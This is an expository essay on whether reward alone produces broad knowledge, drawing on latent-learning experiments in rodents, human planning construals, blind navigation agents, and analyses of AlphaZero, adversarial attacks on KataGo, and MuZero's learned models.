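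A reward theorist can answer that the rats had formed the right habits but lacked the motivation to show them. Clark Hull, the leading theorist of reinforcement, took a similar approach when he added an incentive term to his equations. But if a rat learns as much from a trivial reward as from a daily meal, then the size of the reward mostly affects how well the rat performs and has very little effect on what it learns, which is most of what Tolman argued.

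Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticised them for claiming that these experiments prove reinforcement unnecessary, or that behavioural theories couldn't explain the results. He is right that the experiments don't prove either claim. They show that rats can learn a maze without food at the end, but not that they can learn one without any reward.

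### Mice left alone for a night

Tolman's rats made one run a day while an experimenter watched. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead opened a tunnel from a mouse's cage to a dark labyrinth in the evening and left the mouse alone until morning. The labyrinth has 63 forks and 64 dead ends. For ten mice that had gone up to a day without water, a port at one dead end released a drop of water at most once every 90 seconds. Ten other mice had water in their cages but none in the labyrinth. The researchers excluded one of these from the analysis because it barely entered the labyrinth.

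All ten thirsty mice found the water port within 2,000 seconds. The shortest route from the entrance takes six correct choices, each from three options. The first trips could take hundreds of steps. After about ten drops, the mice made roughly a third as many wrong turns, and late in the night three-quarters of their trips to the water were perfect. Rosenberg and colleagues compare this with a standard laboratory task in which a mouse turns a wheel left or right depending on where a light appears. Mice need about 10,000 trials to learn this task and never get especially good at it.

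Thirst made remarkably little difference to anything else:

| | Thirsty mice, water in the labyrinth | Sated mice, no water there |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the night in the labyrinth | 47% | 44% |
| Share of that time spent exploring | 84% | 95% |
| Efficiency of exploration | 0.385 | 0.384 |

The gap in the second row arises mostly because trips to the water don't count as exploring, and the sated mice had no water to visit. Efficiency is 32 divided by the number of dead-end visits a mouse makes before it has seen half of the maze's 64 dead ends. A mouse that never revisited a dead end would score 1, and one that turned at random would score 0.23.

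Rosenberg and colleagues therefore isolate how a goal affects the experience an animal chooses, and for these mice the effect was small. Both groups also learned the way home, which water had never rewarded. On their first deep trip, nearly all the mice ran home from a dead end without a wrong turn, usually from a part of the labyrinth other than the one they had first entered. Going home was presumably a goal of its own, but the mice hadn't practised it or worked up from short trips home to long ones.

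Mice that explore a maze equally well may not know it equally well. The mice preferred to keep going at a junction and to alternate left and right turns. A simulated mouse with these habits and no memory beyond its last move reached about 87% of the real animals' efficiency, so a mouse could cover the whole labyrinth without a map. The best evidence for a map comes from the thirsty mice. Some time after they had learned the way to the water from the entrance, at least five of them abruptly began to take long, direct paths to it from distant parts of the labyrinth. Rosenberg and colleagues found no such jump in the sated mice, but those mice had no reward to head for. They may have had a map that would have shown in their behavior only once they had a use for it, a possibility Rosenberg and colleagues left to future experiments.

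Two later studies suggest that mice do learn this way. One, *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026), used a three-dimensional labyrinth that can be rearranged. Markus Meister and Pietro Perona worked on both this study and the 2021 one. The 2026 study's computational modelling suggests that much of the learning happens before the first reward, as the animal builds a model of its surroundings. Mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus also learned the task, but took longer because they explored less efficiently.

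In the other study, *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice explored an arena with more than one route to a shelter. They learned the shortest route before they met any threat, and when a threat came they tended to take that route. When their goal changed from exploring to escaping, they could use the layout they had already learned, along with a preference for short routes that seems to be innate. They didn't have to be frightened on each route to learn its value.

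### Whether curiosity counts as a reward

The sated mice spent almost half the night in a labyrinth that held no food or water. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that patrolling was rewarding in itself, and Sutton likewise thinks that our rewards probably include some for understanding the world. One can then describe latent learning as reward learning in which the rats' reward was satisfying their curiosity about what was in the maze.

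A rat that learns a maze on a full stomach will find food sooner when it's hungry, so the reward-is-enough hypothesis doesn't need this defense. The rats that were given no food in the maze are a problem only for the stricter view that animals learn nothing unless a reward soon follows.

The separate conjecture about what learners will achieve in practice is more vulnerable to this evidence. The thirsty and the sated mice explored equally well, and their turning habits differed by only a few per cent, so the water can't have taught them to explore. Rosenberg and colleagues think the habits may be genetic, as tunnel-building partly is in mice. If so, a mouse would be born with an interest in its surroundings, which the pebble collector would have to learn from collecting pebbles. If we count that interest as part of the mouse's reward, the conjecture is true of mice, but no more interesting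 than it was for Aslanides' curious agents.

Appealing to a curiosity reward leaves the hypothesis with some content if one says in advance how curiosity should behave, because experiments can then contradict the prediction. Adding the reward after an animal turns out to know something is no better than crediting the lever-pressing animals with a reward for working. Some researchers have proposed that curiosity works like hunger, so that exploring satisfies it for a while. A mouse that has just come back from the labyrinth should then be the least keen to return. Rosenberg and colleagues found instead that mice were most likely to go back in immediately after reaching the cage, and that the rate fell to a quarter over the next minute. They mention that the mice may only have been checking that the way home was still open, and they suggest keeping mice out of the labyrinth for some hours to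 see whether their interest grows.

If curiosity counts as a reward, the latent-learning experiments don't show that rats learned more than their objective required. Their objective would have included finding out about the maze, and this broader objective would explain their broad knowledge. Studying the effect of a narrow objective on learning would then require a learner with a narrower objective than the rats had.

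### What people notice in a maze

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021, published in *Nature* in 2022), Ho, Abel and colleagues had participants steer a blue dot through a grid to a goal. Each of the first twelve mazes had seven blue obstacles, and the start, the goal and the obstacles changed every time. Participants could see the whole maze, so the goal couldn't limit what they had a chance to learn. It could still affect what they attended to and kept in mind, so the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of limited capacity.

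Ho and colleagues start from the idea that a planner can leave things out of its model on purpose. They call the simplified version of a task a construal, and in the mazes a construal is a choice of which obstacles to consider. Its value is

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|$$

Here *c* is the set of obstacles considered, *π_c* is the best plan for a maze containing only those obstacles, and *U* is how well that plan does in the real maze, where every step subtracts a point. The last term subtracts one point for each obstacle in the set.

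Suppose the courier's map shows three road closures. The high street would take 8 minutes, but it is closed near the far end, and having to turn back would make the trip 15 minutes. The canal road is clear and takes 10. The other two closures are on streets she would never use. The value of her plan is minus the trip time in minutes, less one point for the effort of considering each closure. If she ignores all three, she takes the high street, for a value of −15. If she considers only the high street closure, she takes the canal road, for −11. If she considers all three, she takes the same road, but the value falls to −13. So she should consider only the high street closure, even though her route will avoid it. If the parcel were for another address, she might need to consider a different closure.

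After each maze, the 161 participants in the first experiment rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ho and colleagues divided the 84 obstacles by whether the model expected people to consider them, and then by whether their average awareness rating was above the midpoint of the scale. The two divisions had a correlation of about 0.5. After the first maze, participants knew that questions would follow, so they had some reason to take in every obstacle, but their awareness still depended on the plan.

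Asking people what they noticed is a weak test, so Ho and colleagues built new mazes with obstacles that, like the closure on the high street, matter to the plan but lie far from the best path. They showed 78 participants two obstacles and asked which one had been in the maze. The model predicted how often people answered correctly and how confident they were.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people just remember what they looked at or passed. They showed 88 new participants the same patterns for the same length of time, but gave them an unrelated task. Another 80 followed a trail of breadcrumbs along a path that an earlier participant had taken, so they made the same moves without planning them. The model still helped to predict what the original planners remembered after the researchers accounted for both groups' results.

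In a further experiment the obstacles were hidden, and participants had to hover the mouse over the screen to reveal them one at a time. They tended to reveal the obstacles the model predicted they would consider, and to look at those for longer. Here the goal affected what people saw as well as what they remembered.

A rival explanation is that people search through possible paths in an ordinary way and remember whatever they come across, without choosing what to leave out. Ho and colleagues compared their model with ten alternatives, some based on this kind of search and others on distances in the maze. Their model was one of the two most useful predictors on all nine of their measures, which is good but not decisive evidence for it. On either explanation, people's goals decided which parts of a fully visible maze they remembered.

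The model also doesn't explain how people find a good construal without losing the effort it saves, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. To find the best construal, they had a computer plan with all 128 subsets of the seven obstacles, which takes far more work than planning with all seven. A person who has to examine an obstacle to learn that it can be ignored hasn't saved much effort either. It's also unclear how far the results reach beyond grids. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that earlier work on construals used simple, discrete settings for experimental control, and applies the idea to driving, where leaving a car out of one's plan can end in a crash.

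### The map of a blind agent

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents that, unlike people in an experiment, had no curiosity of their own and no earlier experience of finding their way around. Each agent started in a virtual copy of a real house with an instruction such as "go 5 metres north and 2 metres west", and was rewarded for getting closer to the target and for reaching it. It could sense only its own movement, so it could always track its position relative to the start but could detect a wall only by failing to move forward. Its memory was a list of numbers that a general-purpose neural network updated at each step, and neither the design nor the reward encouraged it to form a map.

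In houses they had never visited, the agents reached the target 95.1% of the time, on paths roughly 62.9% as efficient as the shortest one. For comparison, Wijmans and colleagues programmed a simple agent that heads for the target and follows any wall it hits, and told it each time which direction was better. Its paths were 46% efficient. Without memory, the trained agents almost never reached the target. Their performance improved with longer memory, up to about a thousand steps, or some 89 metres of travel.

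Wijmans and colleagues used probing to look for a map. They froze an agent after its journey and trained a second network to draw a floor plan from its memory, marking where one could walk within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each drawing by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average was 32.5%. The second network could also rely on what it knew about houses in general, and it often added a second wall parallel to one the agent had followed, as in a corridor. To control for this, they moved an agent with random, untrained settings along exactly the same paths, and drawings from its memory scored 12.5%. Both agents had been to the same places with the same amount of memory, so the comparison isolates the effect of training on reward. That training never checked a floor plan, so an error in one could be corrected only if it reduced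 the agent's reward.

A second agent of the same design then started with the first agent's final memory and travelled from the original starting point to the same target. Its paths were 85% efficient, against 62.9% for the first agent, and it mostly walked directly instead of feeling its way along walls. The memory accounts for only 13 points of this 22-point difference, because second agents that started with an empty memory still reached about 72%. Something else about the second agents accounts for the rest.

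Second agents that had to travel in reverse, from the target back to the start, benefited equally. The first agent had no reason to prepare for that journey, so its knowledge of the house extended beyond its own goal. But the second agents had already learned in other houses how to use a memory like this one, and the two journeys require much the same knowledge because they run between the same two points. A trip to a third room would be a harder test.

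Wijmans and colleagues trained another network to work out from an agent's memory where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. The network was worst at recovering excursions, in which the agent had wandered off in a loop and come back. The agent had visited these places, so their loss from its memory comes from limited capacity. This suggests that the memory might be of little help to a second agent with a different target, such as one in a kitchen that the first agent had reached only on a detour.

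Forgetting also complicates the evidence for a map. A second agent may skip a detour because the memory contains the layout of the house, or because the detour is missing from the memory. Wijmans and colleagues say forgetting is part of the explanation. Their case for a map is stronger where second agents cut through parts of the house that the first agent never entered.

The same reward didn't always produce a map. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest routes, and it reached its target every time in that house but never in a new one. More surprisingly, they couldn't reconstruct a convincing floor plan from the memories of agents with a depth camera, even though these agents could sense their own movement, as the blind agents did, and could also see. The information may have been there in a form the decoding network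 couldn't extract. Wijmans and colleagues suspect instead that an agent builds a map only when the task has no easier solution, and an agent that can see the doorway ahead has little need to remember where it was.

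## AlphaZero and what a program learns from winning alone

The blind agents received a little reward for every step that brought them closer to the target. AlphaZero receives a reward only when the game ends, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues use it as their main evidence that one reward can yield many abilities. They note that Go researchers used to treat openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective. AlphaZero only tried to win, and it became good at all of them. It also learned skills that nobody had formalised well, such as balancing territory against influence over the rest of the board. When the same method was applied to chess, AlphaZero learned different abilities, such as keeping its pieces mobile.

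### Learning from games against itself

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result, *v*, between −1 and 1. The search looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, favouring moves that the network rates as likely or that have led to good positions so far. Each time it adds a position, it gets *v* from the network and updates the average value of each move that led there. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that repeats this 800 times before each move in its training games.

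AlphaZero plays both sides of every training game. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the following error for positions from those games:

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

Here *z* is the result of the game for the player to move, *pₐ* is the probability the network gave to move *a*, and *πₐ* is the share of its attempts that the search spent on that move. (The full formula also has a term that keeps the network's internal numbers small.) Suppose the network gave a knight move a probability of 0.1, and the search spent 60% of its attempts on it. Training raises the probability of that move, so the next search starts from a better first guess and the program plays better games to learn from.

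AlphaZero's network starts with random settings, so its first games are random. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reported that the program, given only the rules of each game, reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

The rules are a large exception to learning from winning alone. AlphaZero is given them because its search needs to know which position follows each move. (Its successor, MuZero, had to learn this as well.) AlphaZero uses its own network to judge which positions are good and to predict what the opponent will do. It therefore learns a value function and a policy from reward, and any further knowledge of chess has to be somewhere inside the network that produces them.

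### Looking for chess inside the network

McGrath and colleagues, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for that knowledge by probing. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with a handwritten evaluation function that scores features such as material, king safety, mobility and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player has a pair of bishops or can take the opponent's queen. Using positions from 100,000 recorded games, they then trained a simple predictor for each concept, at each layer of the network and at many stages of its training. They limited each predictor to a weighted sum of a small share of the layer's 16,384 activations, so that it had little capacity to compute the concept itself.

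At the start of training, the network contained very little usable information about Stockfish's overall score for a position. From training step 64,000 of a million onwards, the predictors explained more than 75% of the variation in that score on new positions. Many other concepts became easier to predict from about step 32,000. The network also contained information about whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so it was looking at least one move ahead before any search began.

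McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation, *v*, from these concepts. Material became useful for this at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the weights on the pieces had settled near the values chess books give them. Before seeing these results, Kramnik looked at games between successive versions and concluded that the version at 16,000 steps lost because it misjudged material, and that the one at 32,000 lost to the one at 64,000 mainly because it misjudged king safety.

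A second training run produced much the same concepts at much the same times. But in a well-known position from the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs strongly preferred to bring out a knight and the other two to push a pawn. Professional players consider both moves sound, so the reward did little to favor one over the other.

Some concepts never showed up, including several that count particular kinds of pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to the restriction on the predictors, since there are more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece. Information about threats was easiest to read in the early layers and much harder later. It may be an intermediate result that the network uses and then discards, as one would expect if it has limited capacity and must produce two outputs.

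McGrath and colleagues warn that their method finds only correlations. The network might represent something that usually accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself, and even if it does represent the concept, it might not use it. The results still support Silver and colleagues on the main point, because nobody rewarded AlphaZero for representing king safety. But they don't show that AlphaZero learned more than its goal required, since players invented these concepts to win at chess.

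### Teaching the grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts that people don't already have. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. In each position they compared the line of play the search chose with lines it rejected. Their candidate concepts were weighted sums of activations that were higher all along the chosen line than in the rejected ones, or lower if the point of the plan was to avoid something.

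Most candidate concepts were useless, for instance because they applied to a single position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of the network that rarely chose AlphaZero's move in positions illustrating each concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with that of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because features from human games could explain those concepts as well as features from AlphaZero's games could.

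Four grandmasters (Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Three of the players had only 12 puzzles in each round and the other had 16, so their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

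The grandmasters improved, but the cause isn't clear. An answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero would play, and Schut and colleagues describe no control group who studied unrelated AlphaZero games. The grandmasters may have learned the concepts, got used to AlphaZero's style, or had easier puzzles the second time. The experiment with the weaker network included such a comparison, so it is better evidence that the concepts are real and can be passed on.

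AlphaZero's ideas vary in how new they are. In one puzzle it moves a bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreats. People have long known this trick, but its purpose here seems unusual, because the pawn's advance makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster who tried the puzzle had put the bishop on its natural square at once. AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, so examples like this give some support to the 2021 paper's claim that an agent pursuing reward can find behaviour that imitation would miss.

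### A different goal on the same board

The grandmasters had the same goal as AlphaZero, to win at chess, so teaching them wasn't a goal swap. Asking a network to play a different game isn't one either, because the environment changes along with the goal. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same method learns chess, shogi and Go, but that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

A fairer test would keep the rules of chess and reward a player for winning quickly. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's training includes no penalty for slow wins, and that it sometimes chooses a long plan where a grandmaster would simplify and finish the game. If its predictions are accurate, *v* is close to 1 whether the win is five moves away or sixty, so the search has no reason to prefer the shorter win. The search could still find a quick checkmate within its reach, because it has the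 rules. So the knowledge that would carry over best to the new objective is the rules, which AlphaZero didn't learn from reward. What it knows about king safety would presumably help it to retrain, but neither research team tried this.

AlphaZero's goal is narrower than a human player's in another way. In a drawn position, a person may complicate the game, hoping the opponent will make a mistake. AlphaZero looks for the best move against an opponent as good as itself, because it trained only by playing itself.

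### The ring

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary with a similar method. The main difference was that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's internal numbers, and during a game it could only place stones or pass. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

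The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of its games, but only against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained another adversary, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often lowers that estimate only one move before it loses the stones.

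The ring adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any person. With 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

Human amateurs beat the adversary, although it beats a program that beats professionals. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others have since beaten several other leading Go programs the same way.

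KataGo learns from more than wins, because its network also learns to predict the opponent's next move and who will own each point on the board. But these extra predictions can't be why the trick works, because it also works on ELF OpenGo, which was built as an open copy of AlphaZero.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the trick was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired KataGo, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

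Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. For the first, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, which would fail on large groups.

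The table gives results for ring attacks that the researchers adapted to each program:

| Program | Repair | Positions examined per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Some games start from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same, for longer | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
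| KataGo after the arms race | Nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. For example, a new adversary that hadn't taken part in the arms race won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues still beat every program they tested, usually with a fraction of the computation used to train it. One adversary also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version, which it induced to give away two stones for no reason. The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so the win rates don't cover later versions.

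The vision transformer result is evidence against the developer's explanation. The new program even lost 2.5% of its games to the original ring adversary, which had never played against it before and which any competent amateur can beat.

### What self-play leaves out

Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against an equal that evaluates positions the same way may have little incentive to explore.

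Suppose Black has a ring that White could surround, and the network wrongly rates it as safe. White uses the same network, so unless its search finds the capture, it plays elsewhere. The ring survives, and the network trains on a game in which its rating was correct. Its value function may then be accurate for games against itself but badly wrong for games against anyone who knows how to capture the ring. The courier who never tries the towpath has a similar problem, except that here the opponent has to find the capture.

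Training includes some random moves, but they are unlikely to help. If White had to play ten moves that looked pointless before the search could see the capture, and played each with a probability of one in 20, it would play all ten by chance about once in ten trillion games.

KataGo's misjudgement of rings of stones is better explained by too little experience than by too little information in the reward. A single result after some two hundred moves is a poor guide to which judgement was wrong, but KataGo also learns from the final owner of every point. If it had often lost rings in self-play, that signal would have marked the whole ring as misjudged. It still had the flaw, which suggests that it had played too few such games.

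But lack of experience can't be the full explanation either, because the repairs supplied that experience. In the arms race, 18% of the program's games were against an adversary, and it learned to beat every adversary it had met. It then lost to rings that had a slightly different shape or different stones inside, which people find no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues conclude that, even with many examples, these programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily. The network seems to have learned to recognize particular dangerous rings without learning, as a person does, what makes a ring dangerous.

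More self-play with the same reward therefore doesn't look promising by itself. KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor before Wang and colleagues attacked it. More search helps, but even searching 10 million positions per move didn't fully protect it. KataGo has the exact rules, so its search could in principle find that the ring is lost, but the search relies on the network to choose which continuations to examine.

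Training against more varied opponents is the most plausible remedy. Wang and colleagues suggest using a whole population of players, as the StarCraft program AlphaStar did, or methods that have worked in poker and the board game Stratego. Tseng and colleagues make similar suggestions, but neither team tested them in Go. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computation as defending against them in Tseng and colleagues' arms race. All of these remedies would keep the reward at +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If one of them worked, it would suggest that the weakness came from the environment, because Silver and colleagues count an agent's opponents as part of it, and an agent that plays only itself has a poorer environment than Go could provide.

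### Would a true maximiser have the flaw?

A defender of the reward-is-enough hypothesis can correctly reply that KataGo isn't maximising its reward, as Wang and colleagues showed. Their adversary beat a frozen copy of KataGo 97% of the time, and KataGo trains against copies of itself. It could therefore have earned far more reward by learning the adversary's trick, and its opponent would then have had to learn the defence. Idealised versions of self-play provably end at a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so the reward favoured such a strategy, but KataGo's training didn't reach it.

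Discounting KataGo's blunders because KataGo is only a learner protects the hypothesis, which is about agents that already maximise reward well, but weakens the conjecture about what learners will achieve in practice. It also makes AlphaZero weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because the same caution should apply to AlphaZero's successes. AlphaZero shows that a learner with one reward can pick up many abilities, but not that it will pick up every ability the reward favours.

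KataGo could also come close to the best possible average reward without learning to judge a ring of stones. Suppose one opponent in 10,000 knows the ring trick and always wins with it. A win and a loss differ by 2 points of reward, so those losses lower KataGo's average by only 0.0002 per game. Once the trick is public, any opponent can use it in every game, and the earlier average no longer shows how well KataGo will do.

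## MuZero and a world model built only to predict reward

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, isn't given the rules of a game and has to learn how the game responds to its moves. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to predict only reward, value and its own choice of action. Its goal therefore shaped its world model from the start.

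### Three functions and a search

MuZero consists of three neural networks, which learn together. The representation function *h* turns the agent's past observations into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and a new hidden state. The prediction function *f* takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and a value:

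$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (p^k,v^k)=f(s^k)$$

Here *o* stands for observations and *aᵏ* is the *k*-th action in an imagined sequence.

To choose a move, MuZero applies *h* once to the real situation and then works only with hidden states. The search follows promising actions, using *g* to get from each hidden state to the next, until it reaches an action it hasn't tried. There it applies *f*, adds the value it predicts to the rewards predicted along the way, and updates the average for every action on that path. As in AlphaZero, the network's probabilities help steer the search. MuZero repeats this process 800 times per move in a board game and 50 times in an Atari game, then chooses according to how often it tried each action.

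MuZero's search uses the real game only to find which moves are legal in the current position. It can include illegal moves further ahead, but the network soon learns not to predict moves that never occur in its games. The search can also continue past checkmate, where the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

Training takes a stretch of recorded play, starts *h* from a real situation, and runs *g* through the next five actions that the agent actually took. It then reduces this error:

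$$\ell=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\,\ell^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k},v^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p^k)\Big]$$

The reward term compares the predicted reward with *u*, the reward the agent received. The value term compares the predicted value with *z*. In board games, *z* is the final result, and in Atari it is the rewards over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of what follows. The policy term has *π* as its target and works as in AlphaZero. The formula again leaves out the term that keeps the network's weights small.

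MuZero's training loss has no term that compares a hidden state with the board or screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues say the agent is free to invent "the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041%, where 100% is a human tester's score, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier program, which was model-free.

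In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, but its learned model still worked as well as the real rules when it searched for ten seconds. In Atari, extra search stopped helping after about 100 repetitions, and MuZero played well even when it followed *f* alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that its model of the Atari games was less accurate than its model of Go.

### When a wrong model gives the right values

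Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explained why a model like MuZero's can be good enough. (Two of them, Singh and Silver, also co-wrote "Reward is enough".) Their definition uses the Bellman operator, a rule for looking one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;s'\sim p}\,\big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\,\big]$$

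Take any function *v* that gives each state a number. The operator returns, for each state *s*, the expected reward from one step under policy *π*, plus the discounted number at the state *s′* where that step leads. A learned model has its own rewards and probabilities, so it has its own operator, written with a tilde. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

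$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v=\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and all }v\in\mathcal{V}$$

Suppose an action leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The action itself gives no reward, there is no discounting, and both states are worth 5 under the current goal, so the action is also worth 5. A model that always predicts state 1 gives the same value, so it is perfect for this goal, and training on values will never correct it.

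Now suppose the goal changes so that state 1 is worth 10 and state 2 is worth 0. The action is still worth 5 on average, but the model predicts 10. If another action is certain to bring 7, a planner with the true model will choose it, while a planner with the learned model will choose the first action and lose 2 points on average.

(MuZero couldn't represent the even chance in any case, because its *g* always outputs a single next hidden state. A later version, Stochastic MuZero, handles games of chance such as backgammon, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field.)

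Fewer models pass when the test is more demanding. Call the uncertain action *a*, and add an action *b* that always leads to state 2. A model must now specify *p* and *q*, the probabilities that *a* and *b*, respectively, lead to state 1. The true values are one half and 0.

| What the model must get right | Models that pass |
|---|---|
| The present goal (5 and 5), when the agent always takes *a* | Any *p*, any *q* |
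| The new goal (10 and 0) too, when the agent always takes *a* | *p* = ½, any *q* |
| Both goals, when the agent always takes *a* and when it always takes *b* | *p* = ½, *q* = 0 |

Grimm and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models, and the true model always stays in it. Only the true model matches every policy and every function. In a finite world, one policy per action and as many independent functions as there are states are enough to single it out. With 100 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities amount to 39,600 free numbers. Given a policy for each action, each further independent function lowers the upper bound on how many of these numbers remain undetermined by 400, until it reaches zero.

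But "every function" includes many that the agent's goal would never produce. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) required a model to match only real value functions, the ones that policies have under the agent's actual reward. Many models can meet this requirement, even when it covers every policy. If states 1 and 2 are both worth 5 under the present goal whatever the agent does, no policy's value function distinguishes them. In a grid of four rooms, one of the models they found made diagonal moves that the real grid doesn't allow, yet gave every policy its correct value.

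Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gives the right values for all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, then the best plan in the model is also the best plan in the real environment. An agent can therefore maximise one reward perfectly with an inaccurate model of how the world works, but the proof doesn't extend to other rewards.

MuZero has a weaker guarantee. Under some simplifying assumptions, Grimm and colleagues show that reducing MuZero's loss reduces the model's value error for one policy, the one the agent is currently following. The model may still be wrong about other policies, including the best one. When they added a loss term for the values of policies MuZero had followed earlier in training, MuZero's median Atari score improved slightly.

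### Policies the model hasn't seen

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how accurately MuZero's model predicts reward. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. Because they could run the real simulator for all three tasks, they could compare the model's predicted reward with the actual reward for any sequence of actions.

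The model's predictions for MuZero's own policy were almost exact over short stretches, but the errors grew with each further step, even within the 5 or 10 steps used in training, so the model wasn't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its data. He and colleagues then checked every possible sequence of four actions (eight in the pole task). The less likely MuZero was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models saved early in training were also very inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later. This was less clear in Breakout, perhaps because He and colleagues looked only five steps ahead there.

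The errors matter because planning is supposed to improve on what the agent already does. To see how much the model contributed to planning, He and colleagues replaced the values from *f* with random play inside the model. They also ran the search without the probabilities from *f* that normally steer it, so it could try anything. This search worked to some extent in the pole task, though much worse than with the real simulator, and failed completely in the other two. When they put the probabilities back, planning beat *f* alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but by much less than it did with the real simulator. In Breakout it did not improve on *f*.

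He and colleagues conclude that the probabilities both speed up the search and keep it among familiar actions, where the model is accurate. In the pole task, a search steered by the probabilities made smaller prediction errors than an unsteered one.

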